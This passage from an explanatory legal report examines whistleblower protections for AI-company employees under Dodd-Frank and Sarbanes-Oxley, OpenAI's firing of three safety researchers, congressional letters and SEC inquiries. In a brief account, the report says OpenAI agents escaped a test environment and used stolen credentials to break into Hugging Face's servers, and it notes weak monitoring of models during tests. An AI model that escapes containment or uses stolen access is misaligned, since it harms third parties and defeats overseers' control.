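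The engineer might instead go to a newspaper, as Desiree Fixler did. Fixler worked at an affiliate of the asset manager DWS and believed that it was misleading investors about its environmental, social and governance (ESG) standards. She told her superiors, lost her job in March 2021 and then contacted the Wall Street Journal, which published her allegations on 1 August. The SEC opened an investigation the same day, its staff contacted her two days later, and she filed her form the day after that.

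In September 2023 the SEC ordered a DWS subsidiary to pay $19 million. A full whistleblower award would have been worth between $1.9 million and $5.7 million, but the agency refused to pay Fixler because its staff had contacted her one day before she filed. It explained its decision in an April 2026 order, which Kohn and Yoder (2026) attached to her appeal, *Petition for Review*. Fixler pointed out that staff had repeatedly called her cooperation voluntary. The SEC replied that casual comments by staff could not commit it to an award.

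Fixler's appeal could still change the law on this point. She told the SEC that its definition of "voluntary" conflicts with the word's ordinary meaning. Doe raised the same argument too late, though Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review—Reviewed* called it perhaps the most interesting part of his case. Because Fixler raised it in time, the court may have to answer it.

The comparison with the engineer is close but imperfect, because the DWS subsidiary was an investment adviser and the SEC penalized it under a law specific to advisers. Against an AI developer, the SEC would have to rely on the general antifraud provisions.

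### An engineer who reports a dangerous capability and nothing else

Suppose a colleague has the same test results and thinks the company should not release the model, but the company has told investors nothing about biological weapons. He has no false statement to report, and a dangerous capability alone does not have the "facially plausible relationship" to a securities violation that the SEC looks for. The SEC might refer his letter to another authority, but it has no power to stop the release.

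An employee who wrote to the SEC about a dangerous model, rather than a securities violation, would not be a whistleblower under Dodd-Frank. If the company fired him, he would have to show that he reasonably believed he was reporting a possible securities violation, and his letter would be evidence that he was worried about something else. His contract could forbid the disclosure without violating Rule 21F-17. The federal immunity for revealing trade secrets to officials might not cover him, because it requires a suspected violation of law, and releasing a dangerous model may not violate any. He would have to rely on state law, which has begun to protect some reports about AI risks.

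He might try to recast his warning as a fraud report by finding a company statement that the test results contradict. If he found a specific one, he would be in much the same position as the first engineer. A general assurance on the company's website would give him a much weaker case, and the SEC would investigate the assurance rather than the model.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

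News broke around 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal that they had broken its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information", but did not name the organization. Bloomberg reported that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, according to Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*.

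The dismissals followed a summer of incidents with OpenAI's AI agents. In July, a group of them escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and Korbak was the company's technical contact. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, although "talking to METR" was his job.

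Balesni was working on an agreement between AI companies to keep their models' reasoning open to monitoring. He said that he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them, and that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organizations. Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive's email, which an IT error had left available to her, and had reported it within minutes.

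In a joint letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, the three fired safety researchers denied dealing with outsiders beyond "the mandates of our jobs". They also warned that the dismissals could have a "chilling" effect on colleagues (Dent, 2026, *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*). OpenAI responded on 9 October that it had fired them for a "breach of trust" after an investigation, and that the decision was "not about safety concerns or speaking out".

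Greg Casar, a member of Congress, said OpenAI appeared to be firing whistleblowers. Charlie Bullock, a senior policy director at the research group LawAI, withheld judgment on whether OpenAI had acted rightly because he did not know what the researchers had shared or with whom. Nolan quoted him as saying that existing law protects California whistleblowers from dismissal when they go to the government, law enforcement or someone inside their company. He knew of no law that protects disclosures to outside safety organizations, and thought there probably should not be one.

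Federal securities law leads to the same result. Rule 21F-17 protects communication with SEC staff, and METR is a private nonprofit, so a company can restrict what employees tell METR without breaching the rule. The public accounts of the dispute describe no report to the SEC and no allegation that OpenAI deceived investors. Without a report to the SEC, *Digital Realty* rules out a Dodd-Frank claim. That would change if one of the three had written to the SEC before losing their job, for example to allege that OpenAI had misled investors about the Hugging Face incident, and could show that OpenAI fired them for doing so.

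The researchers' defense also differs from a typical whistleblower's because they say they had permission, rather than claiming a right to speak without it. If they are correct, OpenAI may have treated them unfairly, but that alone would not make the dismissals unlawful, because California employers can generally dismiss staff without giving a good reason unless a contract or a specific law prevents it.

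Two days before OpenAI dismissed the researchers, its president, Greg Brockman, signed a White House accord under which AI companies would work with an independent auditor or evaluator. Koch (2026), writing with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, criticized OpenAI for promising to share information with evaluators and then reportedly firing people for doing so. The criticism assumes that the researchers shared only what their jobs allowed, which OpenAI disputes. President Trump called the accord's commitments "morally binding", but an employee cannot rely on a moral commitment in court if the company later decides that he told an evaluator too much.

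The larger disagreement is over whether the law should protect such disclosures. Politics and Rights Review's *Whistleblower Protection Should Follow the Warning* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that protection should depend on the warning, not on who receives it. The idea has some appeal for AI because METR's staff can judge whether a model is dangerous and the SEC's investigators mostly cannot. Bullock's doubts are also reasonable, since a private group may have no legal duty to keep what it learns secret, and details of OpenAI's infrastructure could help someone attack it. A law that protected good-faith disclosures only to evaluators the company had already given access would avoid much of that risk. It might have helped Korbak, if his account is right, but not an employee who took the same documents to a group of their own choosing.

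## What changes when an AI developer sells shares to the public?

An AI developer that sells shares to the public comes under Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (18 U.S.C. 1514A), which protects employees even if they have complained only to a manager. Employees who have complained only to a manager have no claim under the Dodd-Frank Act after *Digital Realty*. Section 806 has covered Anthropic, the maker of Claude, since November 2026, but it does not yet cover OpenAI, which remains a private company.

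### Which reports Section 806 protects

Section 806 forbids a covered company to dismiss, demote, suspend, threaten or harass an employee for reporting certain violations. It protects reports to a federal agency, a member or committee of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with authority to investigate or stop misconduct, such as a compliance officer. It does not protect reports to journalists or outside safety organizations.

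The employee's report must concern mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, or a violation of an SEC rule or another federal law on fraud against shareholders. The employee must reasonably believe that the conduct falls into one of these categories, but does not have to prove it.

Because Rule 21F-17 is an SEC rule, Section 806 protects an employee of a listed company from dismissal for telling the legal department that the company's severance agreement violates it. An OpenAI employee who made the same complaint only internally in 2024 would have had no claim under Section 806 or Dodd-Frank.

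The protection may also cover employees who report fraud against people other than investors, because it includes reports of wire fraud. Wire fraud is a scheme to obtain money or property through false statements sent electronically, so a developer could commit it by using invented test results to sell a model to hospitals. The Department of Labor's review board held in *Sylvester v. Parexel* (2011) that the fraud need not harm shareholders, though some courts have required a connection to them.

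In *Wadler v. Bio-Rad* (2019), the Ninth Circuit narrowed another part of the list by holding that "rule or regulation" of the SEC does not include statutes, such as the ban on bribing foreign officials.

### How an employee brings a claim

The employee must complain to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, part of the Department of Labor, within 180 days of the retaliation or of learning about it. If the department has not made a final decision within 180 days of the complaint, the employee can take the case to federal court and ask for a jury trial.

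According to Zuckerman Law's *Whistleblower Rewards and Protections Wiki*, the employee must show that she made a protected report, that the company knew about it, that the company took an unfavorable personnel action against her, and that the report was a "contributing factor" in that action. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court held that she does not have to prove that the company intended to retaliate. The company can still win if it shows by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. A listed developer that said it had fired a researcher for mishandling confidential files would have to meet that standard.

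An employee who wins gets the job back, lost pay with interest, and compensation for other losses, including legal costs. Zuckerman Law, which represents whistleblowers and is looking for clients, cites jury verdicts of $11 million and $5 million, but these are unusually large.

Section 806 also voids any agreement to waive its protection, and any agreement made before a dispute arises to send claims under it to private arbitration. By contrast, two federal appeals courts have allowed employers to require arbitration of Dodd-Frank retaliation claims.

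| | Sarbanes-Oxley, Section 806 | Dodd-Frank, Section 21F |
|---|---|---|
| Employers covered | Mainly companies with registered securities | Any employer |
| Must the employee have told the SEC? | No | Yes, before the retaliation |
| Time limit | 180 days | Up to six years in most cases |
| Where the claim starts | Department of Labor | Federal court |
| Lost pay | Once, with interest | Twice, with interest |

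An employee of a listed company who writes to the SEC and also tells her manager may be able to use both laws. The main risk with Section 806 is its short deadline. Someone who spends seven months negotiating with a former employer before filing has already lost the claim.

### When the protection begins

The text reproduced in *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)* covers companies that have securities "registered under section 12" of the Exchange Act or must file reports under section 15(d). Anthropic's path to the stock market shows when a company meets either condition.

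On 1 June 2026, Anthropic (2026) confidentially submitted a draft registration statement, the document that a company must file before a public offering. Submitting a draft does not register any shares. SEC staff comment on it in private, and the company can abandon the offering without publishing the draft.

Anthropic's public filing on 26 October did not bring it under Section 806 either. Section 15(d) applies once a registration statement "has become effective", and Anthropic said in its announcement that its statement had not become effective.

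A court would probably infer that Congress deliberately left companies with pending offerings out of Section 806 of Sarbanes-Oxley, because the section does not use the term "issuer" for the companies it covers. Section 2(a)(7) defines that term to include a company whose registration statement is still pending, and an employee could argue from this definition that Congress meant protection to begin when the company files publicly.

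The SEC declared the registration effective on 18 November, according to Anthropic, and the duty to report under section 15(d) began then. The shares were due to start trading on Nasdaq the next day. Section 12 bars a company's shares from trading on an exchange until their registration under that section takes effect, so that registration had to take effect by the first day of trading. The closing of the sale, which Anthropic announced on 20 November, did not affect employees' protection.

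A company can also come under Section 806 without a public offering if it has to register its shares under Section 12(g). Registration is generally required once a company has more than $10 million in assets and either 2,000 holders of a class of its shares or 500 holders who do not qualify as wealthy or professional investors. People who received their shares as pay usually do not count toward those limits, which helps large technology companies stay private.

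These dates leave a gap in protection. Suppose an accountant at a company with Anthropic's timetable complains to her manager in October that the draft prospectus overstates revenue. If the company fires her on 17 November, she has no claim under Section 806. If it fires her on 19 November, she has a much better argument, because the statute forbids retaliation by covered companies and her employer is now one. The company could still reply that the law did not protect her complaint when she made it. The gap falls in the months when a company is writing its most important statements to investors and employees who check the drafts may find the most to report.

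### SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI

SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, raised $75 billion when it went public in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The original whistleblower protections, in the Department of Labor's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* (2002), do not mention subsidiaries such as xAI. In 2010, Congress extended them to subsidiaries whose financial information the parent includes in its consolidated accounts. Accounting rules generally require a parent to include the businesses it controls, so xAI's employees should be protected.

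Anthropic's offering valued the company at $1.5 trillion. It also allows employees to begin selling their vested stock (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*). That could weaken one source of pressure on people who leave, because a threat to cancel shares has little effect on someone who has already sold them.

The public learned of OpenAI's confidential IPO filing on 8 June (ABC News, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026). In September Sam Altman ruled out a listing that year and said the company had a lot to do on safety and alignment (Ma, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, 2026). On 19 November Ortutay reported that OpenAI did not plan to go public until 2027. The confidential filing gives OpenAI's employees no more protection under Section 806 than they had in 2024.

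### Employees of contractors

Some employees of private companies can use Section 806 because their employer works for a public company. The Supreme Court established this in *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), which involved the Fidelity mutual funds. The funds were public companies with no employees, and private firms managed them. According to the National Law Review, two former employees of those firms said they lost their jobs for raising concerns about the funds' cost accounting and about errors in a draft SEC registration statement.

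The Court ruled 6–3 that the law protects employees of a public company's private contractors and subcontractors, according to SCOTUSblog's *Lawson v. FMR LLC*. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote the opinion. In dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected that this reading could let a babysitter sue a parent who worked for a public company.

The majority acknowledged possible limits but did not rule on them. According to Morgan Lewis' *SOX Protections for Employees of Public Companies’ Contractors and Subcontractors* (2014), these included requiring that the contract last for a significant period and that the employee's report relate to the contractor's work for the public company.

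OpenAI supplies models to Microsoft, a public company, under a long-term arrangement. An OpenAI employee who learned that Microsoft was deceiving its shareholders about those models could argue that OpenAI is Microsoft's contractor. The argument would be weaker if OpenAI were deceiving Microsoft. In *Gibney v. Evolution Marketing Research* (2014), a federal judge in Pennsylvania dismissed a claim by a contractor's employee who had reported that his employer was overbilling a publicly traded client.

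*Lawson* could also help employees of firms that test AI models. If a private testing firm has a long contract with a listed developer, and an employee tells her manager that the developer's prospectus misstates her results, the firm is not allowed to fire her for it. But Section 806 protects employees, not businesses, so it would not stop the developer from dropping the firm.

### What a public filing adds

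A private AI developer can describe its models to investors in presentations that most of its staff never see. Once it sells shares to the public, it has to publish its description, so any employee can compare it with what they know.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) contains more than 90 pages of risk disclosures, according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. It warns that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as quoted in Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). In its warnings about AI agents, the company also said that human reviewers may be unable to keep pace, according to Franzen's *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (2026).

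A company can mislead investors by warning that something might happen when it already has. The Ninth Circuit accepted that theory in a 2023 case against Facebook, and the Supreme Court agreed to review the decision but then dismissed the case without ruling. If a listed developer warns that reviewers "may" fall behind its agents, an engineer there who knows that they stopped checking most of the agents' work months ago can point to a specific statement and a fact that undercuts it.

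When a company goes public, it can also break SEC rules by saying nothing. Under *Macquarie*, pure silence does not violate the main antifraud rule's ban on misleading statements. But SEC disclosure rules require a company going public to describe the material factors that make its shares risky, so omitting one can itself be a violation. If an engineer's employer had not told investors that its model could help with biological weapons, the engineer would have a possible violation to report, provided the danger was serious enough to matter to investors.

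The SEC does not independently verify such facts. The cover of Anthropic's filing has the standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus. The SEC may therefore miss an omission that only insiders can see.

To report fraud in a prospectus, an employee would need to identify a fact that the filing misstates or a required one that it omits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argued that the company mentions existential risk only briefly, treats most alignment problems as ordinary ones and is "downplaying the danger quite a lot". An employee who agreed would have a weak case on that basis alone, because it is a judgment about emphasis.

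Listed companies must disclose material legal proceedings, including any they know a government authority is considering. Under that rule, a company can leave an SEC investigation out of its filings for a long time. In 2012 a federal judge in New York held that the rule did not require Goldman Sachs to disclose a Wells notice, in which SEC staff warn that they intend to recommend charges. If OpenAI publishes a prospectus that does not mention the 2024 complaint, the SEC may still have investigated the complaint.

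A company going public generally has to file its equity plans as exhibits to its prospectus, and these can show whether it may cancel shares an employee has already earned. It does not usually have to file the severance agreements of ordinary staff.

Sarbanes-Oxley also requires the audit committee of a listed company's board to set up a channel for employees to report concerns about accounting and auditing confidentially and anonymously. The company need not accept reports about dangerous models through it.

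### Safety concerns that stay outside

*Nielsen v. AECOM* (2014) shows how hard it can be to turn a safety complaint into a claim under Section 806. Christian Nielsen, a fire safety engineer at a public company, said the company fired him for reporting that a colleague had let designs pass as approved without proper review. The Second Circuit ruled against him because he could not reasonably have believed this was shareholder fraud. Although a failure to review fire safety designs could kill people, he had not shown how it would matter to the company's investors.

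A researcher who tells her manager that a model is too dangerous to release faces the same difficulty. She has to connect the danger to fraud or an SEC rule, though she doesn't have to cite a law by number.

Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation does not close this gap. The company must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people its conduct affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. An employee who reports that the company has neglected that purpose is describing a possible breach of Delaware corporate law, which is not on Section 806's list.

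Risk disclosures are also written for investors. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, quoted a warning about how governments might react to Anthropic's safety stance, a risk to its business. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that the filing contains little about risks to everyone else and called for a second prospectus addressed to the public. Under current law, a harm to outsiders belongs in the filing only if it could affect the value of the shares.

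## What did members of Congress ask, and what did OpenAI answer?

Within four weeks after the July letter leaked, lawmakers sent Sam Altman three letters about employees who want to report concerns. OpenAI answered the first in writing and responded to the second with a press statement. No reply to the third appears to be public. OpenAI is not known to have given any of these lawmakers a copy of a contract, so its answers left the whistleblowers' allegations about the contracts' wording untested.

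### The five senators' letter of 22 July 2024

Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, wrote to Altman with three other Democrats (Ben Ray Luján, Peter Welch and Mark Warner) and the independent Angus King. They asked 12 questions and requested answers by 13 August. Most of the questions concerned cybersecurity, testing and computing power for safety research, but four concerned employees (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024).

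The senators asked Altman to confirm that OpenAI would not enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements against current or former staff. They also asked him to commit to removing any other provision that could penalize employees for publicly raising concerns, such as a power to exclude someone from a tender offer, in which buyers offer to purchase equity from employees and other holders. OpenAI's equity does not trade on an exchange, so a tender offer may be an employee's only chance to sell it, and excluding critics can make their equity nearly useless even if they keep it.

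In one of their remaining two questions about employees, the senators asked how staff could raise safety and cybersecurity concerns and what happened to those concerns afterwards. In the other, they pointed out that OpenAI requires its suppliers to forbid retaliation and give whistleblowers a way to report, and asked whether OpenAI did the same.

These questions only partly matched the complaint. The whistleblowers had complained about obstacles to contacting regulators, but the senators asked about penalties for employees who speak publicly. They cited the Washington Post's story about the complaint in a footnote but did not mention consent clauses, award waivers or the SEC. OpenAI could have answered all 12 questions without saying whether its contracts required permission to contact a federal agency.

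Stephen Kohn, the whistleblowers' lawyer, called the requests "not sufficient" to undo the chilling effect on staff, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI* (2024). He wanted to know what the company was doing to become "an organization that welcomes oversight".

### OpenAI's reply of 31 July

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied almost two weeks before the deadline. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers*, he pledged that the company would not enforce non-disparagement agreements against current and former employees unless they were mutual. In a mutual agreement, the company also promises not to criticize the employee.

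The exception for mutual agreements could matter under Rule 21F-17. If a mutual agreement does not exempt reports to the SEC, the employee faces the same obstacle as someone who signed a one-sided agreement, regardless of what OpenAI promised in return. The number of people with mutual agreements is not public.

The senators asked about OpenAI preventing equity holders from selling in tender offers. Kwon wrote that OpenAI had never canceled anyone's vested equity and would not do so, whatever they had signed. This did not address whether people who kept their equity could be stopped from selling it.

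Warren and Trahan (2024) described other parts of the reply in a letter to Altman the following week. Kwon wrote that OpenAI had introduced an "Integrity Line" in March 2024, which let staff report safety concerns and legal violations anonymously. This was two months before Vox reported on the exit agreements, so neither that report nor the July letter can have prompted it. An internal line is also no substitute for access to a regulator. After *Digital Realty*, the Dodd-Frank Act would not have protected an employee who used only the Integrity Line from retaliation.

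Kwon added that the employee handbook prohibited retaliation and stated that staff could report to any federal, state or local government agency. This assurance is the part of his known writing most directly relevant to the complaint. But the D. E. Shaw case showed that such a policy does not make up for a contract that contradicts it, so judging the assurance would require seeing OpenAI's contracts.

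### Grassley's three requests

Charles Grassley, whose office had given the July letter to reporters, wrote to Altman on 1 August. His staff had already spoken to OpenAI's on 19 and 29 July and requested records. Grassley (2024) set a deadline of 15 August for three requests:

1. Had OpenAI changed its employment, severance, non-disparagement and nondisclosure agreements to remove the restrictive provisions? If so, he wanted the updated versions.
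2. How many requests had OpenAI received from employees since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities? He wanted all records of each one, including which authorities it concerned, what kind of information the employee wanted to disclose and whether OpenAI had permitted it.
3. How many SEC investigations had OpenAI faced since 2023? He wanted the basis and outcome of each.

These requests came much closer to the complaint, and especially to the alleged consent clause.

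The updated agreements would have shown whether employees still needed permission to give confidential information to an agency. They would have shown less about earlier terms, because a lawful contract from August 2024 could have replaced an unlawful one. Grassley's letter did not ask for the old versions, although his staff had asked OpenAI for documents on past agreements as well. Even by answering only "yes," OpenAI would have conceded that there were restrictive provisions to remove.

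The records of employee requests could have shown how a consent clause worked in practice. Suppose OpenAI had reported receiving three requests and refusing one (these numbers are invented). The requests would suggest that employees believed they needed permission. If the refused employee had wanted to tell the SEC about possible fraud, the refusal would be an obvious attempt to impede a report. The two approvals would also be a problem, because the company would have learned in advance who was going to an agency. Grassley needed the details as well as the number because some requests might have had nothing to do with misconduct, such as a researcher's request to brief a government laboratory.

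An answer of zero would have been harder to interpret. It could have meant that the contracts contained no consent clause, that employees stayed silent rather than identify themselves, or that they went to an agency without asking for consent, as the OpenAI whistleblowers presumably did.

A full answer could also have given Grassley's office the names of employees who had wanted to report, because he asked for "all records" and did not tell OpenAI to remove names.

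OpenAI's answer to the question about SEC investigations could have revealed whether the agency was examining its contracts, though not their wording. The SEC generally will not confirm an investigation, but a company is usually free to disclose one. If OpenAI had answered that there were no investigations, Congress would have learned little about the complaint, because SEC staff can work on a case for some time before they contact the company.

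### OpenAI's response to Grassley

OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois answered Grassley through the Washington Post. She said OpenAI's whistleblower policy protected the right to raise issues with any government agency. She added that the company had voided non-disparagement provisions "for all current and former employees" in May and had since updated its documents to reflect this.

Her statement was broader than Kwon's letter of the day before because she left out the exception for mutual agreements. Her answer to Grassley's question about revised contracts amounted to a partial yes, and she did not provide the contracts. "Accordingly" referred to the non-disparagement terms, so an employee could not tell from her answer whether OpenAI had also changed a consent clause or an award waiver. She did not say how many requests employees had made or mention SEC investigations.

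The same day, Altman posted on X that OpenAI wanted current and former employees to "feel comfortable" raising concerns. He also said that in May the company had voided provisions that let it cancel vested equity, and that it had never used them. The post is evidence that OpenAI had held this right, and the SEC does not need proof that a company enforced a restriction.

Grassley's spokesperson, Clare Slattery, told the Post that OpenAI had not yet provided the documents his staff had requested in July. No written reply to his letter appears to be public, though OpenAI may have answered privately. A later press release from Grassley's office promoting a whistleblower bill, *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, still referred to AI companies' "alleged use" of restrictive agreements. That wording is weak evidence that he never received contracts that would have settled the matter.

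### Warren and Trahan ask which document governs

Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, both Massachusetts Democrats, wrote to OpenAI on 8 August and asked for answers by 22 August. Much of their letter concerned safety reviews and Altman's personal investments. They had read Kwon's reply, and asked for evidence to support his claims about employment terms.

They quoted the July letter's four allegations in full and asked which document governs if the handbook conflicts with an employment, severance, non-disparagement or nondisclosure agreement. This was probably the most useful question any lawmaker asked. If OpenAI had said the agreement governs, the handbook would not have helped someone whose agreement contained a consent clause. If it had said the handbook governs, employees could have quoted that answer back to the company, though the agreement might still have violated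 the rule, as D. E. Shaw's did.

Warren and Trahan also requested:

- the current handbook and every earlier version used since January 2022;
- the messages that OpenAI had sent to current and former employees in May and July 2024, and the documents it had updated in July;
- an account of any further steps to tell people about the changes;
- the number of reports to the Integrity Line, how many had reached the board, what came of them and whether OpenAI had disciplined anyone who made one.

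The old handbooks could have shown when OpenAI began telling staff that they could contact the government. If that notice first appeared in July 2024, the company could hardly have used it to defend contracts from 2022. The messages to former employees would have shown whether OpenAI told them only that they could criticize the company, or also that they could report to the SEC and keep any whistleblower award.

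Neither Warren and Trahan nor the five senators asked for the old employment agreements. The SEC already had examples as exhibits to the complaint. Even with complete answers, Congress would have had to infer the agreements' contents from OpenAI's descriptions of what it had changed.

### Why OpenAI did not have to answer

A letter from a member of Congress is a request. To compel an answer, Congress normally needs a subpoena, a formal order to testify or hand over documents. Ranking members and individual members cannot issue subpoenas or open official investigations, according to *Congressional Oversight and Investigations* (2024), a guide by the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service. They may ask private companies to cooperate voluntarily, as these lawmakers did.

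Grassley signed his letter as the ranking member of the Senate Budget Committee, its senior member from the minority party. He would have needed the Democratic chair's support for a subpoena. The committee would also have had to show that its inquiry fell within its jurisdiction and served a valid legislative purpose. OpenAI could have argued that a committee on the federal budget had no jurisdiction over a private company's severance terms.

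Schatz chaired the Senate Indian Affairs Committee at the time and Warner chaired the Intelligence Committee, but they signed as individual senators. Employment contracts at a technology company were not an obvious subject for either committee. Most Senate committees also require the chair to get the ranking member's consent before issuing a subpoena.

A company that ignores a letter from a member of Congress mainly risks bad publicity, whereas anyone who defies a subpoena risks criminal prosecution for contempt of Congress or a court order to comply. In one respect, answering a letter can be riskier than staying silent, because it is a crime to lie in an investigation or review that a committee or office of Congress conducts under its authority. It is unclear whether that law covers a reply to an individual senator, but a cautious company lawyer might still prefer a short press statement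 to a detailed letter.

The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) points out that federal agencies have strong incentives to cooperate with lawmakers. Congress controls the agencies' budgets and powers. OpenAI did not depend on Congress for its budget, but it worked with government agencies and had a great deal at stake in how Congress regulated AI.

The letters led Kwon, an OpenAI executive, to put the company's pledge on non-disparagement in writing under his name. Eight days later, Warren and Trahan were using his letter to question the company. A former employee threatened by OpenAI could also cite the pledge, even if a court did not treat it as binding. Lawmakers can use what they learn, including a company's failure to answer, to argue for hearings or new legislation.

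### The Casar letter of October 2026

On 10 August 2026, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, first wrote to OpenAI about security incidents involving its models. The company replied on 31 August. Two days later, Casar complained that OpenAI had not said in its reply whether it would guarantee that the incidents would not recur. He called its unwillingness to provide information "deeply concerning" and demanded full answers by 15 September. He made the same criticism of Anthropic, according to his office.

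On 29 October Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote again, this time also about OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers. Constantin (2026) reported in *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers* that they asked 11 sets of questions and wanted answers by 13 November. They asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They also asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information.

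Another question was whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns, including people who had talked to safety groups or oversight bodies. Like Grassley's request for records of employee disclosures, this question was about how OpenAI treated people who wanted to speak, which no one could learn from reading a contract. In its answer, OpenAI would need to distinguish safety groups from government bodies, because Rule 21F-17 covers only reports to the SEC.

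The lawmakers also gave an example of what a company can leave out of a voluntary reply. They cited a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. OpenAI had not mentioned these warnings in its August reply to Casar, and the lawmakers knew to ask about them only because of the newspaper.

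The deadline passed on 13 November, and no reply from OpenAI appears to be public. Republicans controlled the House, so none of the 20 signers chaired a committee that could have issued a subpoena.

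## What has the SEC done since the complaint?

As of early December 2026, the SEC had not announced any action against OpenAI over its employment agreements, or that it had cleared the company. Nothing public shows whether SEC staff opened an investigation into the agreements. The SEC can compel a company to produce such contracts, which members of Congress could only ask OpenAI to share.

### What the public record contains

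The SEC's web page *Whistleblower Protections* (2024) lists 34 actions over attempts to impede reports, from KBR in April 2015 to the hedge fund manager Two Sigma in January 2025. OpenAI is not on the list. The SEC last reviewed the page in April 2025, but law firms that track its cases have reported only one order under Rule 21F-17 since then, against the shoe retailer Foot Locker.

The SEC did not immediately comment when the July letter leaked, according to ABC News. *OpenAI Whistleblowers File SEC Complaint Over Safety Risks*, an article on the recruitment site WhatJobs, dated the complaint to June 2024 and reported that the SEC had responded to it. The article also said it was unclear whether an investigation had begun. The response may have been a routine acknowledgment of receipt.

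OpenAI's own filings do not help, because its registration statement is still confidential, and even a public prospectus could leave out an SEC investigation.

### Why an investigation could stay hidden

SEC staff can begin by asking a company to provide documents voluntarily, but they need a formal order of investigation to issue subpoenas. If they conclude that the company broke the law, they present their findings to the commissioners, who can authorize a lawsuit or an administrative case, according to SEC guidance quoted in PYMNTS's *SEC Investigates Whether Sam Altman’s Politicking Misled OpenAI Investors*. The public normally learns of the matter only after that vote, so OpenAI could have given the SEC its contracts without anyone outside knowing.

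Until March 2025, the SEC's director of enforcement could issue formal orders. The commissioners must now approve each one by majority vote, according to *Takeaways for SEC enforcement* by K&L Gates lawyers Flinn and Kornobis (2025). They therefore expected staff to rely more on voluntary requests, which may slow investigations but leaves more room to resolve them informally. They also noted that Paul Atkins, who became SEC chair in April 2025, had committed to telling businesses about technical violations before taking enforcement action.

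An investigation of OpenAI could therefore have ended without a public announcement. The SEC (2026) reported that it investigated and closed 1,095 matters in fiscal 2025, and it also mentioned several where market participants had corrected their practices. OpenAI had already started rewriting its exit agreements, so it would be a natural candidate for that treatment.

As a rough guide to timing, the SEC issued its order against Foot Locker 23 months after its staff contacted the company in June 2024, around the time the whistleblowers filed their complaint about OpenAI. By December 2026 the OpenAI complaint was at least 29 months old. The delay makes an order look less likely than it did in 2025, but one is still possible, because a private company with several kinds of contract could take longer to investigate than a retailer with one faulty clause.

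The SEC's silence is much better evidence that OpenAI has not settled, because the SEC publishes its settled orders. Someone who reads only the agency's press releases could still miss an order. Flinn and Kornobis counted one press release about an enforcement action in September 2025 and 43 in September 2024. The SEC published its Foot Locker order with a short administrative summary, according to NYU SEED, a university database of SEC cases.

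### The earlier inquiry into OpenAI's investors

The SEC investigated OpenAI over a different question, whether its investors were misled. In November 2023 the company's board fired Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications". He returned less than two weeks later. In December the SEC sent OpenAI a subpoena, and the Wall Street Journal revealed the inquiry at the end of February 2024, as Bloomberg's *US SEC Probes Whether OpenAI Investors Were Misled, WSJ Says* (2024) reported.

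The New York officials running the inquiry wanted to know whether OpenAI had misled its investors. They sought internal records from current and former OpenAI officials and directors, and asked some senior OpenAI officials to preserve documents, according to ABI's *SEC Investigating Whether OpenAI Investors Were Misled*, a summary of the Journal's story. Some people familiar with the inquiry called it a predictable response to the board's statement. One said the SEC had not identified any specific statement by Altman as misleading.

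No outcome of the SEC's inquiry into possible fraud on investors appears to be public. The whistleblower complaint cannot have prompted that inquiry, because the subpoena came about half a year earlier. The whistleblowers also complained about contract terms rather than investor fraud, so even if the SEC dropped the inquiry, that would not show whether the contracts broke Rule 21F-17.

The inquiry nevertheless makes the complaint look more serious. From December 2023, SEC investigators wanted information from people who had worked with Altman. If those people had signed agreements requiring OpenAI's permission to disclose confidential information to federal authorities, as the whistleblowers alleged, some may have hesitated to volunteer what they knew. The SEC can subpoena people who hesitate, but only if it already knows whom to ask. It could have passed the complaint to the New York team,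 but there is no public evidence that it did.

Senator Grassley's request for the number of SEC investigations of OpenAI since 2023 remains unanswered. If the Journal's report was correct, there was at least one. But a count of one would not have shown whether the SEC was examining the contracts.

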